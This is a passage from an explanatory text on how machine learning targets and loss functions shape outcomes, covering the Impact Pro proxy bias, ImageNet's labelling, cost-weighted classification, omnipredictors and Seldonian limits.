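When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the target to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

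### What happened afterwards

The study does not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study also found that the algorithm predicted cost well, but this does not address the regulators' complaint that it underestimated health needs.

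Two of the researchers, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, later worked with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators on bias in their algorithms. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of the bias they found. Some algorithms have the right target but predict it badly for certain groups, often because the training data contained few people from those groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate for Black patients, probably for this reason. Other algorithms have the wrong target, which the *Playbook* describes as "far more common". It gives no count of cases, and organisations that asked for help may not be typical, but it reports the same problem in finance and criminal justice.

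Researchers still predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) modelled costs for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It checked the model for bias by comparing predicted with observed costs for each racial group. Impact Pro did well on a similar comparison. The check is appropriate if an insurer wants to budget, but it cannot show whether the model would select the right patients for extra care.

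Other work has looked for ways to catch or limit the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests whether a method called AEquity can identify which of three targets (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) is biased, using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs matters when the target is biased. The equation above suggests why this choice would matter. An input such as distance from a clinic may add no information about illness but still help to predict spending. Adding it lowers the error on cost but worsens the ranking by need.

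### How ImageNet got its labels

The cost of care is a different quantity from need, so anyone who asks what the target is can at least see the substitution. Image labels look much more like the truth. The well-known 2012 network learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers then used for years to measure progress in computer vision. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) investigated how those photographs got their labels.

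ImageNet's creators took categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and typed each one into several search engines. The search term became the proposed label for every picture it returned. Crowd workers then saw a grid of pictures with one category's description and selected every picture that contained such an object, whatever else was in it. They did not choose between labels or know what the other categories were. A worker who saw one breed of terrier in the grid for a similar breed therefore had little reason to reject it.

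Tsipras and colleagues collected new judgements on 10,000 of the pictures, ten per category. For each picture, they assembled about 14 candidate labels from the original label and the predictions of ten networks, then repeated the original yes-or-no task for each label. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. The researchers then showed new workers the best-supported labels side by side and asked them to label each object and choose the main one. These workers found objects from at least two categories in 2,156 pictures, and for 650 of these most workers chose a main object that didn't match the official label.

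Networks nevertheless predicted the official label for those 650 pictures much more often than random picks among the objects would have. One category is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Its pictures often show a soldier whose uniform people consider the main object, yet the networks predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the networks have probably learned that uniforms are common in pictures with that label, while the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". This pattern comes from how the collection was put together, and a network that uses it scores better on the benchmark without necessarily getting better at recognising objects elsewhere.

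The labels were still useful, since more accurate networks also made fewer blatant mistakes and gave answers that people accepted more often. Accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on pictures with several objects than on pictures with one. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted any object in the picture as correct, so the official score had marked some reasonable answers wrong. By 2020 ordinary crowd workers accepted the best networks' answers almost as often as the official labels, and could no longer tell whether a further gain came from better recognition or from a closer fit to ImageNet's peculiarities.

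### Whether accuracy justifies a decision

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome and make decisions about individuals based on that prediction. An example is a college that uses a model to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits them accordingly. Training a model to copy the college's admissions officers would not count, because the model predicts no future event. Nor would applying a fixed test-score cutoff, which involves no machine learning.

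Wang and colleagues argue that developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and that each claim fails for reasons that better engineering cannot easily remove. The systems are appealing because they seem to settle a policy question by measurement. Officials need only name an outcome, and the most accurate predictor becomes the rule. But if that outcome differs from what people care about, high accuracy in predicting it is little evidence of how well the system predicts what they care about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A child welfare office in Allegheny County wants to find maltreated children, but its screening tool predicts whether an agency will place a child in foster care.

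Even a correct prediction may not indicate what to do. Tutoring will not help a student whose predicted risk of dropping out is high because the family is moving to another city. Two children may get the same risk score, one because of poverty and the other because of abuse, and need very different responses. Wang and colleagues report that they found no real policy problem where a prediction is all one needs. Defenders of prediction like the example of an umbrella, where a forecast of rain is enough. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to connect prediction and intervention, and all four members of the Wang group were among its co-authors.

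Their other objections include training data that differ from the people being judged, the limited predictability of social outcomes, and the difficulty of appealing against a model's decision. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and examined eight, including Impact Pro, against seven objections. They found some support for every objection in every case and concluded that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. But much of this support is partial or comes from similar systems, and they chose the eight cases for their importance and how well they were documented. Their findings justify asking a developer for evidence but are not enough to condemn a system nobody has examined. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues replaced the draft's phrase "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that the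 problems cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

### Compared with what?

If a court gives up its risk tool, judges still have to decide whom to release, and they have biases too. Their biases are harder to measure because nobody can have a judge decide the same cases afresh with one detail changed. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist, told a reporter in 2019 that his team had compared algorithms with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education. The algorithms were biased, "but less so than the people", according to the article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. On this view, a predictor's failure to meet its purpose is not enough reason to stop using it.

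Ghani's analyses were unpublished, and other comparisons are less favourable to predictive tools. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They cite another in which the Allegheny tool's recommendations differed more by race than those made before its introduction. It is right to compare these tools with people, but each system needs its own comparison, which must also include alternatives such as a simple published rule or a lottery among qualified applicants.

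People can also replace a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the measured bias this way and concluded that "label biases are fixable". A future outcome can be a better target than human opinion. For example, a model trained on which patients later became ill can learn to find signs of disease that experts overlook in scans, while a model trained on the experts' readings learns to overlook them too.

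Changing the target works where somebody has recorded something closer to the purpose. Hospitals had diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills, so the developers could have chosen another target. Courts have no record of crimes that never led to an arrest or a report, and switching from arrests to convictions would leave the effects of policing in the data. Obermeyer's and Wang's groups agree more than their titles suggest, since the *Playbook* advises organisations to suspend or discontinue a biased algorithm they cannot improve.

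### What a reviewer can check

The *Playbook* describes a health system whose staff call their software a "risk engine". When asked what it predicts, the team leader says that it predicts risk. According to the promotional material, the target is medical spending over the next year, but further questions show that the staff use the software to find patients whose health is about to get worse. A reviewer can likewise begin by writing down the purpose without naming the target or using a vague word, such as "risk", that could cover both. No automatic test does this, because the training data contain the target but not the purpose.

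The next step is to list the people for whom the target does not match the purpose, and the direction of the error. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect welfare fraud and used inaccurate claims as its target. These included honest mistakes, as Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, and investigators later found more errors by the algorithm along lines of age and disability. In Allegheny County, families who pay for private therapy do not appear in the public records that the tool uses, while poorer families do. A fairness test that uses the same target cannot replace this list, because it inherits the bias of the records. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a company that filters job candidates, whose model can pass such a test for this reason.

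Finally, the reviewer can compare the model's scores with a second measure of the purpose. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before use, sets three conditions for this measure. It must not depend on the training target, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's input data. The framework sets a threshold of 0.70 for the rank correlation between the scores and this measure. If no available measure meets the conditions, the model neither passes nor fails, and the developers have to find a better measure. For Impact Pro, blood pressure and blood sugar readings come closer to meeting these conditions than a count of chronic illnesses does, because diagnoses were among the algorithm's inputs.

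Coston proposes a statistical test for cases in which people can name something the model should not be predicting. Let $y_1,\dots,y_M$ be acceptable stand-ins for the purpose and $\tilde y$ the forbidden outcome, such as an applicant's race. The model passes if the data give good evidence that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,f(x))\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_j,f(x))\big]\quad\text{for every } j$$

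so that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. The test first recalibrates the scores for each outcome, since otherwise a rare outcome could look easier to predict than a common one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass does not prove that a model is predicting race, but Coston argues that it should send the developers back to their choice of target.

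The result depends heavily on which stand-ins people accept. Impact Pro would probably pass if high cost were the only acceptable outcome and race the forbidden one, because it predicts cost well. Adding uncontrolled blood pressure or diabetes to the acceptable outcomes would make the test harder to pass.

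## Deciding how much each kind of error costs

Once a hospital has chosen what its network will predict, it still has to decide how bad each mistake is. A missed case of pneumonia can kill the patient, whereas a false alarm usually leads to another examination. These are the only two kinds of mistake when there are two possible answers, so the hospital can decide how much weight to give each. Calling a dog a cat is a different mistake from calling a cat a dog, so a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories can make 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 kinds of mistake, and almost nobody decides how bad each one is.

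### Equal prices by default

Unless someone gives different errors different weights, they all count equally. As in next-word prediction, a network's cross-entropy loss is the same whether it puts the probability it didn't give the correct label on a similar label or an absurd one.

This does little harm in itself, because cross-entropy is a proper loss and true probabilities are useful however serious each kind of mistake is. Weighting all mistakes equally matters more in the decision rule. Most image classifiers return the most probable label, which minimises the number of mistakes. This is the best rule only if all mistakes are equally bad.

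In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. When *Wired* tested the service in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked the terms.

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell blames the Google Photos error on the loss, which he thinks probably penalised every mistake equally. He adds that Google would have found it very hard to specify in advance how bad each mistake really was. *Google Photos Labels Black Users as Gorillas*, a short entry on bad.technology, a website about technology failures, instead blames training data with too little diversity. Google has not published the data or the loss, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

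Judging correctly how bad each error is might not have been enough if the data were poor. Suppose Google had decided that labelling a person as a gorilla was 10,000 times as bad as leaving a gorilla unlabelled. The program should then show the label only if a gorilla is at least 10,000 times as probable as a person. A network that has seen few Black faces could easily get such a small probability wrong. Blocking the label amounts to treating the error as infinitely bad. This works even if the probabilities are wrong, but nobody can then search for their pictures of gorillas.

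### Grading mistakes by severity

Researchers have tried to derive the 999,000 penalties from a tree of categories instead of setting them by hand. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the tree the smallest category containing both the correct and predicted labels is. By this measure, confusing a dog with a car is much more severe than confusing two breeds of dog. They found that well-known ImageNet networks had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but that the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

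They tried two ways of putting severity into the training loss. The first, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of a label into steps down the tree. The probability of "Labrador", for instance, is the probability of "animal", times that of "dog" given "animal", times that of "Labrador" given "dog". The loss adds up the log losses of the steps, with a weight for each:

$$\ell=-\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,\ln p\big(\text{category}_l\mid\text{parent}_l\big),\qquad \lambda_l=e^{-\alpha h_l}$$

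Here $h_l$ is the depth of the category in the tree. A larger $\alpha$ gives less weight to the fine distinctions further down the tree, and $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. The other method, soft labels, spreads each training label over neighbouring categories, so that a picture of a Labrador counts partly as a picture of other dogs.

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on 608 ImageNet categories and on pictures of 1,010 species from the volunteer-built iNaturalist collection. The table shows some results for hierarchical cross-entropy. In the last column, a correct answer has a severity of zero.

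| Pictures and loss | Share misclassified | Average severity of a mistake | Average severity over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet, $\alpha=0.2$ | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| iNaturalist, ordinary cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist, $\alpha=0.1$ | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
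| iNaturalist, $\alpha=0.5$ | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |

Light grading helped slightly on iNaturalist without reducing accuracy. Strong grading made the average mistake milder on both collections, but it also made mistakes more common, and the average severity over all pictures rose.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues explain how this happens in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021). Suppose one network makes ten mistakes of severity 10, and another makes the same ten plus ten more of severity 2. The second network is plainly worse, but the average severity of its mistakes is 6 rather than 10. When they counted mistakes at each level of severity, they found that strongly graded networks made about as many severe mistakes as ordinary networks, and many more mild mistakes.

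Grading also made the predicted probabilities less reliable. Karthik and colleagues measured the average gap between each network's confidence and its accuracy. On the ImageNet categories, the gap was 1.6 percentage points for ordinary cross-entropy and 57 for one strong setting of soft labels, which a standard correction reduced to 11. Hierarchical cross-entropy did much less damage. Some damage is almost inevitable with soft labels, because even when a picture clearly shows a Labrador, the network gets its lowest loss by giving some probability to other dogs.

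They therefore left the training loss alone and applied the prices afterwards, using a rule they take from a 1973 textbook. If $C_{kj}$ is the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $j$, the program gives the answer with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{k}(x)=\arg\min_k\sum_j C_{kj}\,p(j\mid x)$$

For example, a network estimates that an object by the road is a lamppost with probability 0.40, a car with probability 0.35 and a bus with probability 0.25. Confusing the two vehicles has a loss of 1, and confusing either with a lamppost has a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 1.80 for answering "lamppost", 1.55 for "bus" and 1.45 for "car". The best answer is therefore "car", even though a lamppost is more probable.

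This rule ranked the likely labels better than the specially trained networks did, with almost no loss of accuracy. It seldom changed the top answer because modern networks usually give one label a probability above one half. Karthik and colleagues prove that, in that case, no set of costs derived from a tree can make another label the better choice. However, the proof depends on the costs being symmetrical, and the cost of missing a disease differs from the cost of raising a false alarm.

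A tree of categories is also a poor guide to harm. Humans and gorillas belong to the same biological family, so a loss based on biological taxonomy would give the Google Photos mistake one of the smallest penalties. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, used human ratings instead. For each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, fifty crowd workers rated how reasonable it would be to mistake it for each of the others. A network trained with these ratings classified 91.2% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 91.9% for ordinary training and 86.0% for training with ratings derived from the WordNet database.

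Crowd workers then rated some of the networks' actual mistakes from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more reasonable ones. On ImageNet, the average rating was 1.5 for ordinary training and 2.9 for training weighted by WordNet, while accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.7%. The improvement in ratings is large, but the ratings cover only fifty pictures, chosen from those that both networks got badly wrong, so they don't measure how often either network makes such mistakes.

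Olmo and colleagues also point out that a reasonable mistake is not necessarily safe. People would find it odd if a self-driving car mistook a kangaroo for a boy, but the car would stop. Mistaking it for a bottle would be much more dangerous. The right penalty for an error depends on what somebody will do with the answer, and neither a tree nor a survey about resemblance includes that.

### The price of a missed pneumonia

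With two answers the calculation is simple. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case of pneumonia costs 99. If the probability of pneumonia is $q$, flagging the patient has an expected cost of $1-q$, and sending the patient home has an expected cost of $99q$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$1-q<99q,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>0.01$$

For other penalties, the threshold is the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. Equal penalties give the usual threshold of 0.5.

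If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 99, flagging 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of pneumonia causes 980 false alarms and costs 980. Sending them all home misses 20 cases and costs 1,980. If the chance is 0.5%, flagging them all costs 995 and sending them all home costs 495. A hospital that doesn't know its own cost ratio can ask how many healthy people it would be willing to re-examine to find one more case. If the answer is 19, the threshold for flagging a patient is 0.05, and the network itself doesn't need to change.

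Engineers often put the ratio into training instead, by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. The network then no longer reports the true probability. For patients whose true probability is $q$, the output with the lowest weighted log loss is

$$p=\frac{99q}{99q+(1-q)}$$

A true probability of 0.01 becomes an output of 0.5, and 0.10 becomes 0.92. Flagging patients whose output is above 0.5 is then the same as flagging those whose true probability is above 0.01. If the network learned perfectly, weighting the loss and moving the threshold would flag the same patients.

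Engineers also use such weights to stop a network from missing a rare disease. Giving rarer categories more weight has the same mathematical effect as deciding that errors on them are more serious, so engineers who only meant to balance their data may be making that decision unintentionally.

### Weighting during training or afterwards

Because real networks learn imperfectly, it can matter whether errors are weighted during training or afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues tested what they call the aligned learning premise, the belief that training a network on people's actual priorities makes it serve those priorities better. They trained some networks with a weight of 99 to 1 in favour of one category. They trained others with ordinary cross-entropy and converted the outputs afterwards with the formula above, extended to many categories.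 They scored all the networks by the weighted loss, which only the first group had trained on.

For the medical test, they used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, and a 121-layer network that had already been trained on ImageNet. For the other tests, they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They ran every experiment five times. They also scaled the weights so that both groups had the same loss before training, which rules out a difference in the size of the loss as an explanation for the results.

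The table shows averages over the five runs. Utility is the score for the final answers, with each correct answer weighted by the importance of its category. Lower loss and higher utility are better.

| Emphasised category | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
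| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray categories, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

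Ordinary training followed by adjustment gave a lower average loss in every case. For pneumonia, its worst of five runs (0.755) beat the best run with weights in training (0.796), and the adjusted network was ahead after every pass through the data. The two sets of runs overlapped only for infiltration. The adjustment is essential, though, because weighted training comfortably beat the ordinary network on pneumonia when Autor and colleagues did not adjust its predictions.

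### Why the weights can get in the way

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks guided by the same loss function. The network has to learn how probable each disease is and choose an output given what it has learned. The weights correctly shift the output towards pneumonia. But they also change how much the loss falls when the network learns to tell patients apart, which affects learning because training follows the slope of the loss.

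Suppose a group of patients each have a 50% chance of pneumonia, as far as the network can tell. With more training, the network could find a feature that splits them into equal halves with chances of 30% and 70%. Under ordinary log loss, finding the feature lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611, a gain of 0.082. A weighted loss could instead use weights of 1.98 for patients with pneumonia and 0.02 for those without, which have a ratio of 99 to 1 and the same average as before. The best output is then 0.99 before the split, and 0.98 and 0.996 for the two halves after it. Finding the feature lowers the weighted loss from 0.0560 to 0.0527, a gain of 0.003. The slope towards the feature is much shallower because the network would give nearly the same output with or without it.

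This distinction arguably doesn't matter, because a hospital with a threshold of 0.01 will flag both halves anyway, and a loss function that reflects its priorities ought to ignore differences that change no decision. Near the threshold, the weights don't reduce the gain from splitting a group. If the network can split a group with a 1% chance into halves with 0.2% and 1.8%, the gain is 0.0041 with the weights and 0.0037 without them. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training might therefore be better where the early learning is very easy.

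Their account can explain the results only if what a network learns from the middle of the range also helps it elsewhere. This is plausible, since the layers of a network share features, and a feature that separates 30% from 70% may also separate 0.2% from 1.8%. But the experiments measure the final loss, not which features the network failed to learn.

Some of the damage may have a simpler cause, which is that the network could fit the peculiarities of a few heavily weighted pictures. Pneumonia makes up only 0.3% of the training pictures, roughly 190, but with a weight of 99 they account for almost a quarter of the total weight. This can't explain all of the damage, because the largest percentage reduction was on CIFAR-10, which has plenty of cats. Cats carried about 92% of the total weight there, leaving very little for learning the other nine categories, which fits the incentive account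 better.

### How general the result is

All these experiments use images, and all but one emphasise a single category at one extreme ratio. The gains in utility are much smaller and less regular than the gains in loss, and for two of the diseases there was no gain. A doctor who sees only the final answer might not notice the difference. Three of the four economists had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found a statistically significant but economically small effect. They suspect that the problem grows with the number of categories.

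Earlier researchers mostly expected the timing to make little difference. In 2001 Charles Elkan, who derived the threshold formula for general costs, conjectured that putting costs into training would not matter much. Vanderschueren and colleagues compared strategies in 2022 and concluded that including the costs in the decision mattered more than the choice between the two stages. The new finding is that weighting the training can make results worse, even by the measure the weighting is meant to improve.

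*Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) seems to contradict that finding. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training that took account of the costs led to less costly mistakes than ordinary training did. The two results are compatible if the ordinary network gave its most probable answer, since Autor and colleagues also found that using weights in training was better than using none. In the same paper, a method that also estimates how uncertain the network is reduced the cost by at least a further 55% on digits and 38% on CIFAR-10. Karthik and colleagues provide some independent support for applying the costs after ordinary training, which also worked better on their different data and with another kind of cost.

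An engineer can find out whether the weights help a particular system, without relying on any of these papers, by training one network with the weights and one without, adjusting the second, and comparing their costs on held-out cases. This takes only one extra training run. Without the adjustment, the comparison will wrongly favour the weights.

### One predictor for many losses

If a network gave the true probability for every patient, a hospital could find the best decision for any set of error costs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and a predictor can be right on average but useless for a particular decision. Suppose a network predicts a 2% chance of pneumonia for 1,000 smokers, of whom 35 have it, and for 1,000 non-smokers, of whom 5 do. The prediction is right for the whole group, since 40 in 2,000 is 2%. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 99, the hospital flags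 everybody, at a total cost of 1,960. Flagging only the smokers would cost 1,460, made up of 965 for false alarms and 495 for the five missed cases. No adjustment of the network's output can match that, because the output is the same for both groups.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, in *Omnipredictors* (2021), asked when one predictor can replace separate training for each loss. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of rules to compete against, such as "flag the smokers", and $\mathcal{L}$ a family of loss functions. A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family,

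$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon$$

Here $k_\ell$ converts $p(x)$ into the action that would have the lowest expected loss if $p(x)$ were the true probability. With losses of 99 and 1, it thresholds $p(x)$ at 0.01. This conversion needs no further data. The term $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. The inequality means that someone who trains $p$ once, without knowing the loss, can later do about as well as the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$ for that loss.

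The paper proves that a predictor has this property for a wide range of convex losses if it is multicalibrated. This roughly means that its probabilities are right on average, both overall and within every group that the rules in $\mathcal{C}$ can pick out. The network in the example isn't multicalibrated, because among smokers its 2% should have been 3.5%. An algorithm can build a multicalibrated predictor by repeatedly finding a group where the predictions are off and correcting them. Every correction lowers the squared error, so the process has to end.

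The guarantee depends on the rules in $\mathcal{C}$. If none of them uses smoking, the predictor may still fail to account for it. The original theorem is also limited to yes-or-no targets and losses that depend only on the action and the outcome. An ordinary deep network doesn't automatically meet the condition, although engineers can test it on held-out data for the groups they care about. The theorem adds to the work of Autor and colleagues by giving a precise condition under which waiting to choose the loss does almost no harm, even if the learner never finds the true probabilities.

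### Limits instead of prices

Some requirements are hard to express as a weight on each kind of error. A hospital may be unwilling to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, but may readily require the program to find at least 95% of cases. Thomas and colleagues, whose predictions of students' grades had favoured men, proposed letting users state such limits directly and requiring the training algorithm to meet them with a stated probability.

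Let $D$ be the training data, $a(D)$ the network that the algorithm $a$ returns, and $g$ a measure of unwanted behaviour that is positive when the behaviour goes too far. The requirement is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the data sets that could have been collected. With $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm may return an unacceptable network for at most one data set in twenty. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

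A typical algorithm of this kind splits the data in two. It uses one part to look for a network that scores well on the ordinary objective and seems likely to stay within the limit. It uses the other part for a safety test, which calculates how bad the network's behaviour could plausibly be on new cases. If the result is within the limit, the algorithm returns the network. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

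Suppose the hospital allows the program to miss at most 5% of pneumonia cases, and has kept 2,000 cases for the safety test. Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is at most the observed rate plus $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, which is 2.7 percentage points for $n=2{,}000$. A network that misses 2% of the test cases passes, since its true miss rate is probably no more than 4.7%. With only 500 test cases, the margin would be 5.5 points, and even a network that missed none would fail. Flagging everybody would always satisfy the limit, so the hospital still needs an ordinary objective, such as raising as few false alarms as possible.

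Engineers more often handle such a limit by adding a penalty for the unwanted behaviour to the loss. They then have to guess how large the penalty should be, and a network that behaves well on the training data may not do so on new patients. The safety test deals with both problems, but it needs more data and may leave the engineers with no network. It works only if new patients resemble the old ones and nobody keeps trying new networks on the same test cases until one passes. Somebody must also define the unwanted behaviour. The method could have limited how often Google Photos labelled people as animals, but only if somebody had thought of that mistake beforehand.

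### What people can decide after training

Russell defines the standard model by its fixed, known objective. When a system predicts probabilities, its training objective is fixed, but the people who use it can wait until they make a decision to specify part of their purpose, such as how much each kind of error matters. An emergency department and a screening clinic can use the same network with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05, respectively. If a new treatment makes late diagnosis less dangerous, both can change their thresholds the same day.

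This only works if the system reports its probabilities. A program that reports only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" has already applied somebody's judgement of how bad each error is, and nobody can tell from a "no" that the predicted probability was 2%. The probabilities also have to be accurate near the threshold that people use, and checking this takes a lot of data when the threshold is low. Among 1,000 held-out patients with a predicted probability of 0.01, the expected number of cases is ten, but chance alone will often produce seven or thirteen. Among 10,000 such patients, it is a hundred, give or take about ten.

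Changing how much each error counts also can't separate outcomes that the target combined. If the hospital later decides that missing a bacterial pneumonia is far worse than missing a viral one, a network trained on a single label for both won't help, because its output doesn't distinguish them. The hospital would need new labels and another round of training.

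## What a low error leaves undecided

Suppose a hospital's pneumonia program has a good target and a sensible loss, and makes few mistakes on both the training X-rays and the held-out ones. It can still fail at another hospital, or on a small group of patients at the same one. The error is an average over cases from one source, and networks that work quite differently can reach nearly the same average.

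### Where the remaining error comes from

A trained network's excess loss is the sum of three errors that Maier and colleagues distinguish: approximation error from the limited architecture, estimation error from the finite sample, and optimisation error from the search.

Suppose the hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay from a severity score of 1, 2 or 3, and the three scores are equally common. The average stays are 2, 5 and 10 days, and individual stays vary around these averages with a variance of 4. Even a perfect predictor therefore has an expected squared error of 4. The hospital uses the smallest possible network, which multiplies the score by a single weight $w$. Its expected loss is

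$$R(w)=4+1+\tfrac{14}{3}(w-3)^2$$

The best weight is 3, which predicts 3, 6 and 9 days. Each prediction is off by one day, so the approximation error is 1. The hospital's small sample is slightly unusual, so its training loss is lowest at $w=3.3$, which adds an estimation error of 0.42. The optimisation error depends on where training stops.

| Final weight | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Total excess |
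|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 2.68 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.42 |

A larger network would reduce the approximation error, and more patients would usually reduce the estimation error. Longer training helps only up to a point, since training to 3.3 is worse than stopping at 3. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term because computing time, as well as data, can limit learning. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains that when computing time is the limit, rough optimisation on all the data can beat precise optimisation on part of it.

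Developers of language models use a similar breakdown to plan training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted this formula to the final losses of many training runs:

$$\hat L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, like the 4 in the hospital example, and should equal the entropy of natural text. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. According to the fitted formula, the computing budget for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, would have been best used to train a model of about 40 billion parameters on more text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to another type of language model and recommended 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as the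 2022 rule, with a correspondingly smaller model. Such formulas predict a model's average loss on text like the training text, but not how it will handle any particular kind of text.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Stated formally, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption of Maier and colleagues is that the trained network $\hat f$ has the lowest expected loss of any possible function:

$$\hat f\in\arg\min_{f}R(f)$$

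They argue that this is almost never true, however well people have specified the objective, because any one of the three errors is enough to make it false. This isn't quite right, because the errors can cancel. In the middle row of the table, the optimisation error exactly offsets the estimation error, so a network with no approximation error could meet the objective if training happened to stop at the right moment. Their conclusion still holds, because nobody could rely on that happening.

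However, the assumption is so strict that a hospital learns very little from its failure. A network that predicts a 34.9% chance of pneumonia when the true chance is 35% violates it. Maier and colleagues also infer that an image classifier must misclassify some images, which doesn't follow. If the hospital examines everyone whose predicted chance is above 1%, it will examine the patient whether the network predicts 30% or 35%.

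The harm an error does depends on how large it is and which cases it affects. Suppose a network's predicted probabilities have an average excess squared error of 0.0001. Every prediction could be off by one percentage point, which would hardly matter. Or the network could be exactly right for 9,999 patients in 10,000 and give the last a probability of 0 instead of 1. If the patients it gets wrong all have the same rare condition, the network is useless for them, even though its average loss is the same as if every prediction were off by one point.

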